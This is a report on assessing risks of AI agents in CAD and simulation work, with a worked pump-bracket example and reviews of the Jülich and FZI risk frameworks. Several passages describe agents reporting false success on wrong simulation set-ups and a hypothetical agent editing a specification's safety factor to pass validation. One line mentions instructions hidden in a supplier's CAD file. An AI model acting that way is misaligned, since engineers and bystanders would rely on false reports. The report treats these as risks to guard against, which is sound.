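# Risk assessment for AI agents in engineering and design work

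## AI agents in engineering work and the basics of risk assessment

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses software tools and acts on the results. In engineering, agents use the same programs as engineers: computer-aided design (CAD) software, which makes exact geometric models of parts, and simulation software, mainly for finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small elements (the mesh) to calculate stresses and deformations. By 2026 agents could take over parts of the engineering workflow, the chain of tasks from requirements through design and analysis to release for manufacture. Errors in their output can carry through to manufactured parts. Risk assessment is the methodical study of what could go wrong in such use, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what to do about it.

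The language model in an agent writes text rather than calculating stresses itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) illustrates why the tools matter with the yield strength of a titanium alloy at 400 °C, the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently. A model without tools gives the room-temperature value of 880 megapascals (MPa), while a model with access to a materials database returns 620 MPa. A part sized using the first figure would be about 30% weaker than its designer expects.

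### Products and research systems

Software makers have started with simulation setup, which is slow manual work. In March 2026, Ansys, a simulation company owned by Synopsys, introduced a Mesh Agent that helps engineers configure the mesh, which affects both the accuracy and the computing time of an analysis. According to LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation*, engineers still have to approve the configuration steps, and a second agent, designed to check the physical settings before a simulation starts, was still in testing. Customers had not yet deployed these agents widely. The article relies mostly on a Synopsys product manager, so its forecast of rapid adoption comes from the company selling the agents.

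Model-based design is a second field with a product on the market. Engineers in this field describe a system as an executable model, often in the program Simulink, and test the model before they build anything. In *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*, Rouleau and Ghidella describe an agent that used the Simulink Agentic Toolkit to model how the disk brakes of an ordinary car heat up. The agent first wrote a plan with assumptions, equations, parameters and tests. It built the model and ran the tests only after several rounds of revision. Rouleau and Ghidella give one demonstration and no error counts. Both work for MathWorks, which makes Simulink, so it is more interesting that they warn that an agent can produce models and tests that run without errors but miss the constraints of the real system.

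Other announcements include features that customers cannot yet use. Autodesk (2026) has made an assistant generally available across many of its products, but has only previewed the next generation, with a standalone version planned for 2027. PTC presented agents for its CAD system Onshape in December 2026, with permission controls and audit trails. *How Engineering Leaders Can Avoid AI Pilot Purgatory* (Heiny, 2026) discusses a survey by the simulation company SimScale suggesting that many engineering firms have adopted AI but few have a mature programme.

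Research systems can do some multidisciplinary optimisation, the joint tuning of a design in which several kinds of physics interact. In *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed the thrust chamber of a small liquid-fuelled rocket engine, where changing the fuel mixture affects the thrust, wall temperature, cooling channels and injector all at once. The agent's first search for a cooling layout found nothing within the limits. After an engineer authorised a mixture richer in fuel, the agent repeated the calculations, and eight of 70 candidate layouts met every hard limit. A five-element injector then failed because it spread the flow unevenly, but a four-element one passed all the remaining simulations. This is a single case of preliminary design, tested only in simulation.

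### Errors that stay hidden

Programmers discover many mistakes within seconds because the program crashes. A mistake in a mechanical design can go unnoticed for months, until the first part breaks on a test rig or, worse, in service. Simulating the design beforehand gives limited protection, because a finite-element program will solve a wrongly posed problem as readily as the right one.

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) report results that favour agents, but also a kind of failure that is easy to miss. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. Within 15 simulations it lowered the critical strains by 32%, compared with 10% for an established industrial optimiser from the same starting point. The agent ran on the stent only twice, so nobody knows how much the result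 varies. The researchers deliberately left the simulation set-up to people. When they let six language models set up a much simpler problem, a bar whose best shape was already known, five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran but measured something other than intended, and reported success. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that looks valid and that the agent reports as finished.

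Conventional automation can also fail silently. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues studied the preparation of load data for a jet-engine structure at GKN Aerospace, the first author's employer. A new delivery of loads differed from the previous one in four ways. The new file format would have stopped an ordinary script, and the changed node names would have stopped the analysis that followed. The switch from metric to imperial units and a new correction factor of 1.04 on certain forces would have led to wrong results without an error message. If a script reads pounds as newtons, the forces come out more than four times too small, which an experienced engineer may notice. Omitting the correction factor makes the affected forces about 4% too low, a difference too small to see in a coloured stress plot. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four differences in all ten runs. An agent can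 therefore also prevent silent errors, at least when the task description states the correction, as it did here.

Agents have had particular trouble with boundary conditions, which state where a part is held and where loads act on it. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns engineering drawings into finite-element runs. Every script ran to completion in the test of script generation, but in a separate test of reading drawings the system scored only 0.60 out of 1 on boundary conditions. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that automated about 70% of the analysis of a turbine blade, but people had to pick most of the surfaces for the boundary conditions by hand. Newer models may do better, but boundary conditions will still need checking, because the software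 reports only whether a script runs, not whether it holds the part in the right place.

Written procedures also leave out some requirements, which experienced engineers fill in from memory, often without noticing. At GKN, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues found that the company's written practice omitted such steps, and they had to add them while developing the agent. A new employee would have asked a colleague. An agent may also ask, or it may fill the gap with something plausible and continue.

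### The pump bracket

The following example returns with the individual methods of assessment. It is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

An agent receives a written specification for a bracket that carries a coolant pump. The pump has a mass of 20 kg and hangs on the upright frame of a machine, above a walkway, with its centre of gravity 120 mm out from the frame. Four bolts hold the bracket. It must withstand a shock of five times the pump's weight, about 980 newtons, with a safety factor of at least 2. The aluminium alloy has a yield strength of 240 MPa, so the highest stress must not exceed 120 MPa.

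The agent writes a CAD program for an L-shaped bracket made from plate 150 mm wide and 10 mm thick. It enters the material, load and supports into the finite-element program, generates the mesh and runs the analysis. The peak stress is 80 MPa, at the inner corner of the L, which gives a safety factor of 3. The agent drafts the stress report and requests release. An engineer reviews and signs the report, and the drawing goes to the workshop.

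A hand calculation supports the result. The bending stress in a flat plate is

σ = 6M / (b t²),

where M is the bending moment (force times distance, here about 118,000 N·mm), b the width and t the thickness. This gives 47 MPa. The simulated value should be higher, because stress concentrates in the corner and the formula ignores the corner.

The specification does not mention vibration. The pump turns at 2,900 revolutions per minute, or 48 per second. Every elastic structure has a natural frequency, at which small pushes build up into large movements, and for a mass m on a spring of stiffness k it is

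f = (1/2π) √(k/m).

Treated as a simple beam, the horizontal leg of the bracket has a stiffness of about 1,500 newtons per millimetre, which gives a natural frequency f of about 44 vibrations per second. The running pump would therefore shake the bracket close to its natural frequency, and the bracket could crack from fatigue even though it has a comfortable margin against a single shock. Someone who has mounted pumps before would have asked about the running speed.

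### Hazard, risk and the steps of assessment

Verification means checking that a result meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its real purpose. The bracket passes verification because its safety factor is 3 and the specification requires 2. It fails validation because it has to carry a running pump, which vibrates. More calculation of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, since the simulation and the hand formula both assume a load that does not vibrate. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026), a library of instructions and scripts for agents, has a rule that agreement between tools that share assumptions counts as consistency, not as physical validation.

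A hazard is a state or condition that can lead to harm, such as a pump bracket above a walkway that vibrates near its natural frequency in service. The harm would be the pump falling onto a person. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The same bracket in a locked cabinet at floor level presents the same hazard but much less risk to people. Because risk depends on the setting, an agent's risk cannot be assessed from the agent alone.

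Assessors define the scope, identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and severity, decide on measures, and then monitor the agent's use. For the bracket, the scope covers the agent's model version and tools, the kinds of part it may design, where those parts go, and how far it acts without a person approving each step (its autonomy). The scope also specifies whether the assessment covers only technical risks to the design or also sociotechnical ones, such as engineers losing skill because they no longer do the calculations.

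The assessors identify hazards by following the workflow and asking at each point what a wrong result would look like. The agent may misread the load. It may treat the whole back face of the bracket as fixed when only four bolts hold it, so the analysis misses the bending of the upright leg. It may also reuse the old stress result after a late change to the pump. To prevent this kind of error, He and colleagues wrote software that marks outdated results and blocks their use. Chandrasekhar and colleagues add arithmetic slips, wrong units, formulas used outside their valid range and confident answers without evidence.

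Likelihood is the hardest quantity to obtain, and small tests say less about it than they seem to. Suppose that an agent completes a task correctly in k independent runs without a failure. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use a standard statistical bound for this case: with 95% confidence, the true probability of success p is at least

p = 0.05^(1/k).

The formula gives 0.74 for their ten successful runs. The agent would need 29 successes in a row to support a claim of 90%, and 299 to support 99%. Even then, the figure holds only for that task with those inputs. The team recommends at least ten runs before deployment, with more for critical tasks, and relies on the engineer's review to catch remaining errors. Severity is easier to estimate because it depends on the part and its surroundings, which engineers know how to judge. Assessors should keep the likelihood and severity estimates separate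 for as long as they can, because a single averaged score would hide the difference between a missing dimension that may be frequent but take an afternoon to fix and a wrong load that may be rare but kill someone.

Measures can take a task away from the agent, as Starostina and colleagues did with the simulation set-up. They can also make the agent stop and ask. The agent in *TO-Master* (2026), a system that optimises the layout of material in a part, states the tool and the main parameters before each critical step, waits for approval, and pauses when a tool returns a warning. Other measures add a check, which is any test, tool or review that can stop a wrong result before release. Chandrasekhar and colleagues require a hand calculation with every basic finite-element run, but they have not yet compared agents with and without their library, so they have not measured the benefit of the rule.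 For the bracket, the simplest measure may be to add a line to the specification form for the running speed of any machine that the part carries.

Monitoring matters more for an agent than for a conventional program because the agent can change while the workflow around it looks the same. If a supplier replaces the language model or someone rewords an instruction, the earlier estimate of likelihood is no longer supported. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues therefore require the same test cases to be rerun after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the written design practice. The bracket manufacturer would also need to record what its reviewers send back and what breaks in service, since those cases show which hazards the first assessment missed.

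## Technical and sociotechnical risks: the Jülich classification

In 2025 Göpfert and colleagues at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre in Germany, published a classification of 18 risks of AI-driven product development. Six are technical risks, which concern the correctness, quality or safety of the design itself. The other twelve are sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people, organisations and society use the AI system or change because of it.

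Göpfert and colleagues wrote a perspective paper, so the classification rests on argument and existing literature rather than new experiments. They also assume systems that automate large parts of product development, which is more autonomy than most engineering agents have today. Engineers who use Ansys's Mesh Agent, for example, still approve its configuration steps. Some of the 18 risks barely arise for an agent that only proposes mesh settings.

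### Risks to the design

Design errors and suboptimal designs are the broadest technical risk. A bracket that cracks in service has a design error, while one that weighs twice as much as it needs to is safe but suboptimal, and wastes aluminium in every copy.

Misalignment means that the agent pursues something other than what its user meant. Suppose an engineer wants a cheaper bracket and asks the agent to make it as light as the stress limit allows. The bracket is made from 10 mm plate, its peak bending stress is 80 MPa, and the limit is 120 MPa. Bending stress varies with the inverse square of the plate's thickness, so the agent can thin the plate to 10 × √(80/120), or about 8.2 mm. Because plate is sold in standard thicknesses, the workshop would have to buy the same 10 mm plate and mill it down. The agent did exactly what the engineer typed, but the new bracket saves no material and costs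 more to make.

Göpfert and colleagues also worry that product development will lose touch with the people it should benefit. For example, a designer who visits the machine hall may notice that the fitter reaches the bolts from a ladder, with only one hand free. An agent given only the specification may put two of the bolts behind the pump, where the fitter would struggle to reach them.

Too narrow a context is a related risk. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a rain jacket, which someone might coat with toxic "forever chemicals" if they considered only water resistance and not health or the environment. The bracket's designer makes a similar mistake by accounting for the pump's weight but not for its operation. The last two technical risks are manipulation, for instance by instructions hidden in a supplier's CAD file, and excessive agency, where an agent has permissions that its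 task does not need.

### Risks to people, firms and society

Several of the twelve sociotechnical risks concern how people use an agent's ability to design. Dual use is the use of a civil technology for harm. An agent that can design lighter survey drones can also design lighter armed drones, and both jobs take less skill with its help. Göpfert and colleagues also list lowered sensitivity to unethical behaviour. If a manager wants a device to cheat an emissions test, a team of ten engineers probably includes someone who will refuse or report it. A manager working with an agent has fewer colleagues who could object.

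Systematic biases come from many firms relying on the same few models. If an engineer habitually underestimates material fatigue, the error affects one office's products, but a language model that makes the same error could introduce the same weakness into the products of hundreds of companies. Those companies might all discover it within the same year.

Other risks affect the engineers themselves: unclear accountability, the displacement of tasks and lower job satisfaction. An engineer who used to design brackets and now only approves them has less varied work. For job satisfaction, one of the studies that Göpfert and colleagues cite is a 2024 preprint on AI and product innovation by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The preprint no longer counts as evidence. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the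 university has no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the preprint acknowledges, advised people to stop relying on its findings. Lower job satisfaction remains a plausible risk, but it has less support than the citation suggests.

The remaining risks affect the wider economy. Power may concentrate in the companies that supply the agents. Data breaches may expose drawings, loads and material data to competitors. An economy that depends on AI for research and development gives criminals and foreign governments a valuable target. Faster development may also do indirect harm, such as environmental damage from higher consumption. University researchers may find it harder to study design when they have to compete with large technology companies and work with models they cannot inspect.

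The legal challenges centre on patents. A patent rewards an inventor for disclosing something sufficiently new, inventive and useful. If an agent can produce a thousand bracket variants overnight, many may look new but cost almost nothing to invent. Göpfert and colleagues expect that patent law would then have to reduce the reward or require more inventiveness. They also see a reason to keep some form of registration, because it could help authorities notice dangerous inventions.

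### Eight principles for safer design

Göpfert and colleagues propose eight principles in response. Human control means that people run the overall process and decide what the agent may work on. Human accountability makes people answerable for supervising the agent, since they might otherwise neglect their checks to save money.

Explainable design requires the responsible engineer to understand the product well enough to judge its safety. Explainable AI, by contrast, tries to make a model's inner workings understandable. An engineer can trace how the load travels through an L-shaped bracket into four bolts, even though nobody can trace in detail how a language model arrived at that shape. Explainable design would count against a tangled, bone-like part if nobody could explain what each strut did, even if the part performed well in simulation.

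Tested design is necessary because human understanding is also fallible. If the bracket manufacturer mounted a pump on a prototype and shook it at different speeds, the test would reveal the resonance near 44 vibrations per second that the simulation and the hand calculation both missed.

In constrained design, the agent has a narrow task with clear objectives, and the result is checked for compliance. Göpfert and colleagues prefer designs close to the optimum partly for safety. If every feature must serve the objective, an unexplained hole or rib stands out, and someone can ask whether it has a harmful second purpose. The argument fails when the objective is wrong, as with the 8.2 mm plate.

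Sandboxed design separates the stages of the work and limits what passes between them. An agent can make an invalid design pass validation by changing the requirement instead of the design. Suppose the bracket needs a safety factor of 2, but its peak stress of 150 MPa gives only 1.6. An agent that can edit the specification could lower the required factor to 1.5 and report a pass. Göpfert and colleagues therefore want different parties to set the task, carry it out and validate the result.

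Aligned design means that the system follows its users' intentions and values and asks when in doubt. Göpfert and colleagues call this alignment iterative, because even people who are close sometimes misunderstand each other, so one careful instruction at the start will not be enough. Holistic design means developing and judging the product in its whole setting. This is compatible with constrained design, because a narrow task can still be evaluated broadly. For example, the stress limit of 120 MPa constrains what the agent may propose, but an engineer still has to ask what the bracket will carry. Göpfert and colleagues leave that duty with engineers because it is hard to establish that an AI system has comparable common sense.

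### Matching measures to risks

A table in the paper sets 18 measures against the 18 risks. The measures are the eight principles and ten others, including competition policy, work design, patent reform, regulated access and teaching engineers about the limits of the systems. Dark green cells mark measures that contribute strongly to reducing a risk, and light green cells mark those that contribute moderately. The table swaps the codes of two principles, alignment and holistic design, so the principles' names are more reliable than their codes.

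Fourteen of the 18 measures, including all eight principles, address design errors. Only two of the principles, human accountability and alignment, address dual use, and most of the other measures against it are regulatory. For the indirect risks of faster progress, the table lists only holistic design, research and public debate. A manufacturer that adopted every principle would still depend on governments and competition authorities to address many of the sociotechnical risks.

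Some measures reduce both technical and sociotechnical risks. Sandboxing, for example, limits manipulation and excessive agency, which the classification treats as technical risks, and data breaches, which it treats as sociotechnical. An assessor who considered the two lists separately might pay for the same measure twice or reject it both times as too expensive.

The table is more useful for finding overlooked measures than for choosing between them. The measure "ongoing debate" is marked against all 18 risks, which gives a company no reason to prefer it for any particular one. A mark does not show how much a measure reduces a risk or what it costs. Göpfert and colleagues ask readers to treat the table with caution because it reflects their own judgement. They also doubt some of the measures. Restricting access to design systems, for example, may reduce dual use, but they call its effectiveness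 questionable and expect it to create new problems.

### Testing the split

Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories overlap. They discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says without enough scrutiny, under technical risk, although it is a human habit. They place data breaches under sociotechnical risk, although the cause may be a badly configured server. The split mixes two criteria, since technical risks mostly concern design quality and individuals' safe use of a system, while sociotechnical risks add up across society. By these criteria, automation bias fits the technical group because it lets faulty designs through. The theft of one company's drawings fits the sociotechnical group less well, since the loss may affect only that company.

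Recording cause and harm separately avoids this difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents and records every failure that applied to each, what harm followed and who suffered it. It counts 301 failures in use, such as fraud with faked voices, and 118 in development and evaluation, such as invented facts. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system.

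These proportions do not carry over to engineering. Journalists report deepfakes more readily than a wrong stress analysis that a company corrected in private, and malicious use accounts for 198 of the failures. The incidents are more instructive about how failures combine. For example, a model invented legal cases, and lawyers cited them in court filings without checking them. Li and colleagues recorded both failures because the harm required both. An assessor who had to label the incident either "technical" or "sociotechnical" would leave one out.

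The bracket's missing vibration check can be sorted in the same way, with a third question about who is able to act.

| Question | Answer for the bracket | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the error? | The specification form had no field for running speed, the agent did not ask, and the reviewer compared the report only with the form | Which steps to repair |
| Who suffers the harm? | A person on the walkway, then the machine's owner and the manufacturer | How severe the risk is and whom to warn |
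| Who can act? | The owner of the form, the software supplier and the manager who schedules reviews | Who receives which task |

Classified by cause, the error is both technical and sociotechnical. The agent considered too narrow a context, and the company relied on a form that left out something experienced engineers knew. Classifying by harm also accounts for the person on the walkway, whom a list of software faults would leave out. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, failures in development mostly harmed the system's own users, while bystanders were mostly harmed by what users did with it. A physical product can break this pattern because the model's error can harm people who have never used the agent.

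Sorting risks by who can act on them gives the most practical list, but it can lead a company to assign work to whoever is easiest to instruct. The company can add a line to the form in an afternoon, whereas persuading a software supplier to make its agent ask about vibration may take a year but would protect every customer. If the company records only the actions it can take itself, it will not ask the supplier for that change.

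People who build agents do not seem to separate technical from sociotechnical risks. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of agent products ranked the risks in their own work. A software developer ranked the exposure of confidential information to users first and misaligned actions second, and also included relying on agents too much or too little. A solution architect in healthcare listed effects on human agency, accountability, unauthorised use and the environment. These are individual answers from other industries, but they suggest that practitioners naturally put both kinds of risk in one list.

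The separation is still useful for choosing a method. A team can run an agent on 29 bracket tasks before release and count the failures, but it cannot measure effects on the labour market through repeated trials. A design office can settle most technical risks itself, while many sociotechnical risks also require the personnel department, the purchasing department or a regulator to take part. A sensible register would list each risk once, with its causes, the people it could harm and the people who can act on it. The team would then use the Jülich classification to look for gaps.

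### Assessing risks without a failure rate

The classification gives no likelihoods, and society-level risks often involve no distinct failures to count. The usual alternative is impact assessment, which governments have long used for projects such as roads and dams. Assessors describe what would probably happen without the project and what would happen with it, then judge the difference.

For an engineering agent, assessors begin with the change it will bring, for example that it will prepare 80% of a company's routine stress analyses. They list the groups this affects, including people outside the company, and trace how the change would reach each one. They then estimate how many people would be affected, how badly and for how long, and whether anyone could reverse the effects. Each estimate needs a note on the evidence behind it. Finally, the assessors choose measures, a few figures to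 watch and the values at which the company will reconsider the change.

Li and colleagues used a simple version of this judgement. When an incident report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they considered the worst case. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judged by how many people were affected and how large the harm could be. Considering the worst case suits a first pass, but if assessors do it throughout, they end up giving every risk top priority.

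To assess dual use, the assessors ask what someone with bad intentions could design with the agent that they could not design with a textbook, ordinary CAD software and a few months. This added capability is close to nothing for an agent that draws brackets, but it may be large for one that optimises drone airframes and prepares the manufacturing files, because that agent replaces skills that few people have. The assessors also consider how much damage the product could do and whether the supplier would notice the misuse. Göpfert and colleagues advise against strengthening a system in areas close to high-risk applications without an extensive risk assessment.

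A company can test its dependence on suppliers directly. The bracket manufacturer could switch off the agent for a week and record how many releases slip and how many engineers can still set up the analysis themselves. It should repeat the test each year, because skills fade slowly and a good result soon after the agent is introduced means little. It should also find out which language model each product uses. Two CAD packages from different companies may use the same model, so buying both would give no protection if that model became unavailable.

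Concentration of power is partly measurable. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one supplier's market share in per cent. Five equal suppliers give 2,000. Three suppliers with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 4,400, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index shows whether customers could go elsewhere, but it does not capture the main concern of Göpfert and colleagues. They argue that a monopoly on inventions differs in kind from a monopoly on a consumer good. An assessor would therefore also ask who can refuse a customer access, who can see customers' designs, and whether the supplier also competes with the firms that use its agent.

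### Evidence on engineering jobs

Job displacement is the society-level risk with the most data, although little of it is about engineers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. They found no widespread job loss, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while it had grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

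The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and less from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience. This would fit engineering, where beginners often prepare loads and meshes by following a written procedure, while senior engineers know what the procedure leaves out.

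The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. About 30% of the records lack a job title. Filling in the missing occupations from workers' job histories lowers the estimated employment of young workers in the most exposed group from 92% to 88% of its 2022 level. Both estimates show a decline, but its size depends partly on how the researchers treat incomplete records.

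Brynjolfsson and colleagues place programmers of computer-controlled machine tools in the middle exposure group, along with engineering technicians who have no occupation code of their own. They place machinists one group lower. All these workers therefore belong to the comparison group, where young people's employment grew on average, so the 19% is not a figure for engineering.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also reports a decline among young workers, but traces it to office support and especially customer service. It finds no such decline in the technical occupations where AI capabilities advanced most. Total employment in exposed occupations fell by an estimated 1.89 log points, or roughly 1.9%, with a standard error of 1.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.7 to +1.0 log points, so the data are compatible with both no change and a loss of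 nearly 5%. They cover only two quarters of what the study calls the agent era, which is too short to judge systems that carry out whole engineering tasks.

The wider literature is just as divided. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews one study that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a large US household survey, and another that found average gains in exposed sectors but losses where AI replaces labour directly. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, cites US and British research that agrees with the payroll data on the hiring of young workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, however, finds no clear evidence of a significant fall in technology-sector employment and attributes recent graduates' difficulties to a weak labour market in which few people change jobs.

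The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in several engineering occupations to grow faster between 2024 and 2034 than the 3.1% average for all occupations, with 11.0% growth for industrial engineers. These projections are a useful baseline for an impact assessment, but they cannot show what effect agents will have. Strong overall demand for engineers could also hide a shortage of entry-level jobs.

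Assessors should also distinguish exposure from harm. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work on both people's exposure and how well they could adapt if they lost their jobs. A stress analyst in a city with twenty engineering firms and one in a town with a single factory may be equally exposed but have very different job prospects. To follow adoption, assessors can use FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series on the share of US architecture and engineering workers who use generative AI at work. However, the series counts an engineer who asks a chatbot for a formula the same as one who hands over an entire analysis.

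The bracket manufacturer can collect better data on its own staff. It should count how many junior analysts it hires each year and how many analyses they do without the agent, because a company can stop training beginners without dismissing anyone. If the numbers fall, it could reserve some routine brackets for trainees and use the agent only to check their work. This would take time now, but the company will need experienced reviewers in ten years.

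## Rating each use by autonomy and impact: the FZI framework

The Jülich classification helps a company find risks, but it gives no guidance on how strictly to control a particular use of AI. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis et al., February 2026) offers a quick way to decide. It presents the LLM (large language model) Risk Assessment Framework, by researchers at the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe, Germany. An assessor rates each use of a language model on two scales, autonomy and the impact of a wrong output. A matrix then combines the two ratings into one of four risk classes.

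### The scales and the risk classes

Otten and colleagues based their autonomy scale on the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering society. At level 0 (assisted), the model works only with what the user supplies, for example when it rewords a paragraph of a stress report. At level 1 (guided), it also proposes ideas, such as a different plate thickness, but an engineer approves each action. At level 2 (supervised), it carries out whole tasks while people watch and step in when necessary. At level 3 (fully automated), people use its output without checking it.

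Impact is low if a wrong output has minimal or reversible consequences. It is medium if the output affects the system indirectly, so a mistake can spread to later steps. It is high if the output directly shapes the design or the system's behaviour, or if the model handles sensitive or compliance-related data.

| Risk class | Typical uses | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Documentation support, retrieval | Ordinary quality management and a plausibility check by a person |
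| Low | Summaries, consistency checks, help with design reviews | Continuous monitoring and explainable AI, both recommended |
| Medium | Generating requirements, design proposals or test cases | Validation before deployment, explainable AI, and a person who confirms that each result is correct and traceable |
| High | Outputs that directly affect configurations, control logic or verification results | Comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms, technical safeguards, robust explainability, constant possibility of human intervention, and a structured assurance process |

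The assurance process for the high class should resemble a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Explainable AI may be the hardest of these measures to implement with a language model. A log of the agent's inputs, assumptions and tool calls would be a more realistic substitute.

### A summary, a specification and a bracket

An engineer who gives a model a standard on bolted joints and asks for a summary is using it at autonomy level 0. If she uses the summary only to find the right chapter, the impact is low, so the risk is minimal. If she designs a joint from it, an exception the model left out can lead to a flaw in the joint, which raises the impact to medium. Otten and colleagues list summarisation tools under low risk, which is a sensible default when it isn't known how the summary will be used.

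Drafting requirements ranks higher. An agent that turns a customer's email into a specification for the pump bracket works at level 2, and the framework puts automated requirement generation in the medium class. Otten and colleagues rate a tool that only checks requirements at level 1 with medium impact, which gives low risk. The tool flags unclear or incomplete requirements and suggests new wording, and the user approves every change. A company could therefore lower the class by having an engineer write the first draft and use the model to check it.

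The medium impact rating for requirements is questionable, though. The pump's missing running speed can lead to a serious injury even if every later step is correct. The impact scale mixes the severity of the harm with how directly the model causes it. An assessor should rate the worst harm that could result, however many steps separate it from the model's output.

The bracket agent has high impact because it determines the shape of a load-bearing part. If its drawings go to the workshop without approval, it works at level 3 and the risk is high. If an engineer reviews and signs the finished report, it works at level 2. The risk then seems to be medium, since that class covers design proposals that people can still validate, but a cautious assessor would apply the measures for high risk because the part is safety-relevant. If the engineer approved the loads, the supports and the result one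 by one, the agent would work at level 1.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy differently, into five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The engineer who signs the bracket report would be an approver, at level 4. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only call a calculator can run unsupervised and do little damage. The FZI matrix has no scale for agency, so a bracket agent that can overwrite released drawings gets the same rating as one that can only read them.

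### The comparison with ISO 26262

To justify their two scales, Otten and colleagues compare them with how ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, rates hazards in the car. The comparison does not cover the standard's separate rules for the software tools that engineers use.

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. For ratings of 1 and above, the table follows a simple sum:

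If S + E + C equals 10, the rating is D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and a sum below 7 requires only quality management.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of a failure that could kill (S3) in a situation of medium probability (E3), but that drivers can normally control (C2). The three ratings add up to 8, so the component needs ASIL B.

In the FZI framework, impact corresponds to severity and autonomy to controllability. Otten and colleagues interpret exposure as how often and how widely people use the model, but they leave it out of the matrix. This omission is significant because two agents can fall in the same class even if one produces far more dangerous parts than the other. If one released bracket in a thousand has a dangerous error, an agent that designs two brackets a year will produce a dangerous one about once in 500 years, while an agent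 that designs 2,000 a year will produce about two every year. The matrix also leaves out exposure in its original sense, which for the bracket would be how often someone walks under the pump.

### Low autonomy and control over errors

ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved. In the 2011 edition, a controllability rating of C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. Controllability therefore depends on how well people perform, while an autonomy level only describes how people and the machine divide the work.

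A safety analysis of lane-centring systems by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, illustrates the difference. In some partly automated cars, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over at once if the system fails. Because drivers had reportedly misused such systems, the analysts rated five hazards twice, first for an attentive driver and then for an inattentive one. Four of the hazards rose from ASIL B to D, although the level of automation was the same, and the fifth was already at D. The analysts cited one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers needed about ten seconds to refocus on the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in ten seconds.

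Engineers have more time than drivers, since days or weeks may pass between the agent's report and the finished part. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a proposal for using language models in systems engineering, supports human approval on the related ground that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the results within an approved process. This describes existing practice fairly, but safety then depends on whether the verification can find the error. The bracket's reviewer compares the report with a specification that does not mention vibration, so more time would not help the reviewer find the error.

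Otten and colleagues' example of a high-risk use supports this objection. A system decides whether a law applies to a situation, and its users know too little law to check the answer. Otten and colleagues rate the system as fully automated even though people read every answer. By the same reasoning, the bracket agent is supervised for a mistyped load, which the reviewer can compare with the specification, but fully automated for the missing vibration check. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would not show this difference.

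Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, address part of the problem by classifying uses of language models in safety-critical engineering on a third scale, the observability of the model's output, as well as by impact and autonomy. A hole diameter on a drawing is easy to observe, while an assumption the agent never wrote down is not. They also warn against rejecting such tools without good reason, which is itself a risk if the tool would have caught errors that people miss.

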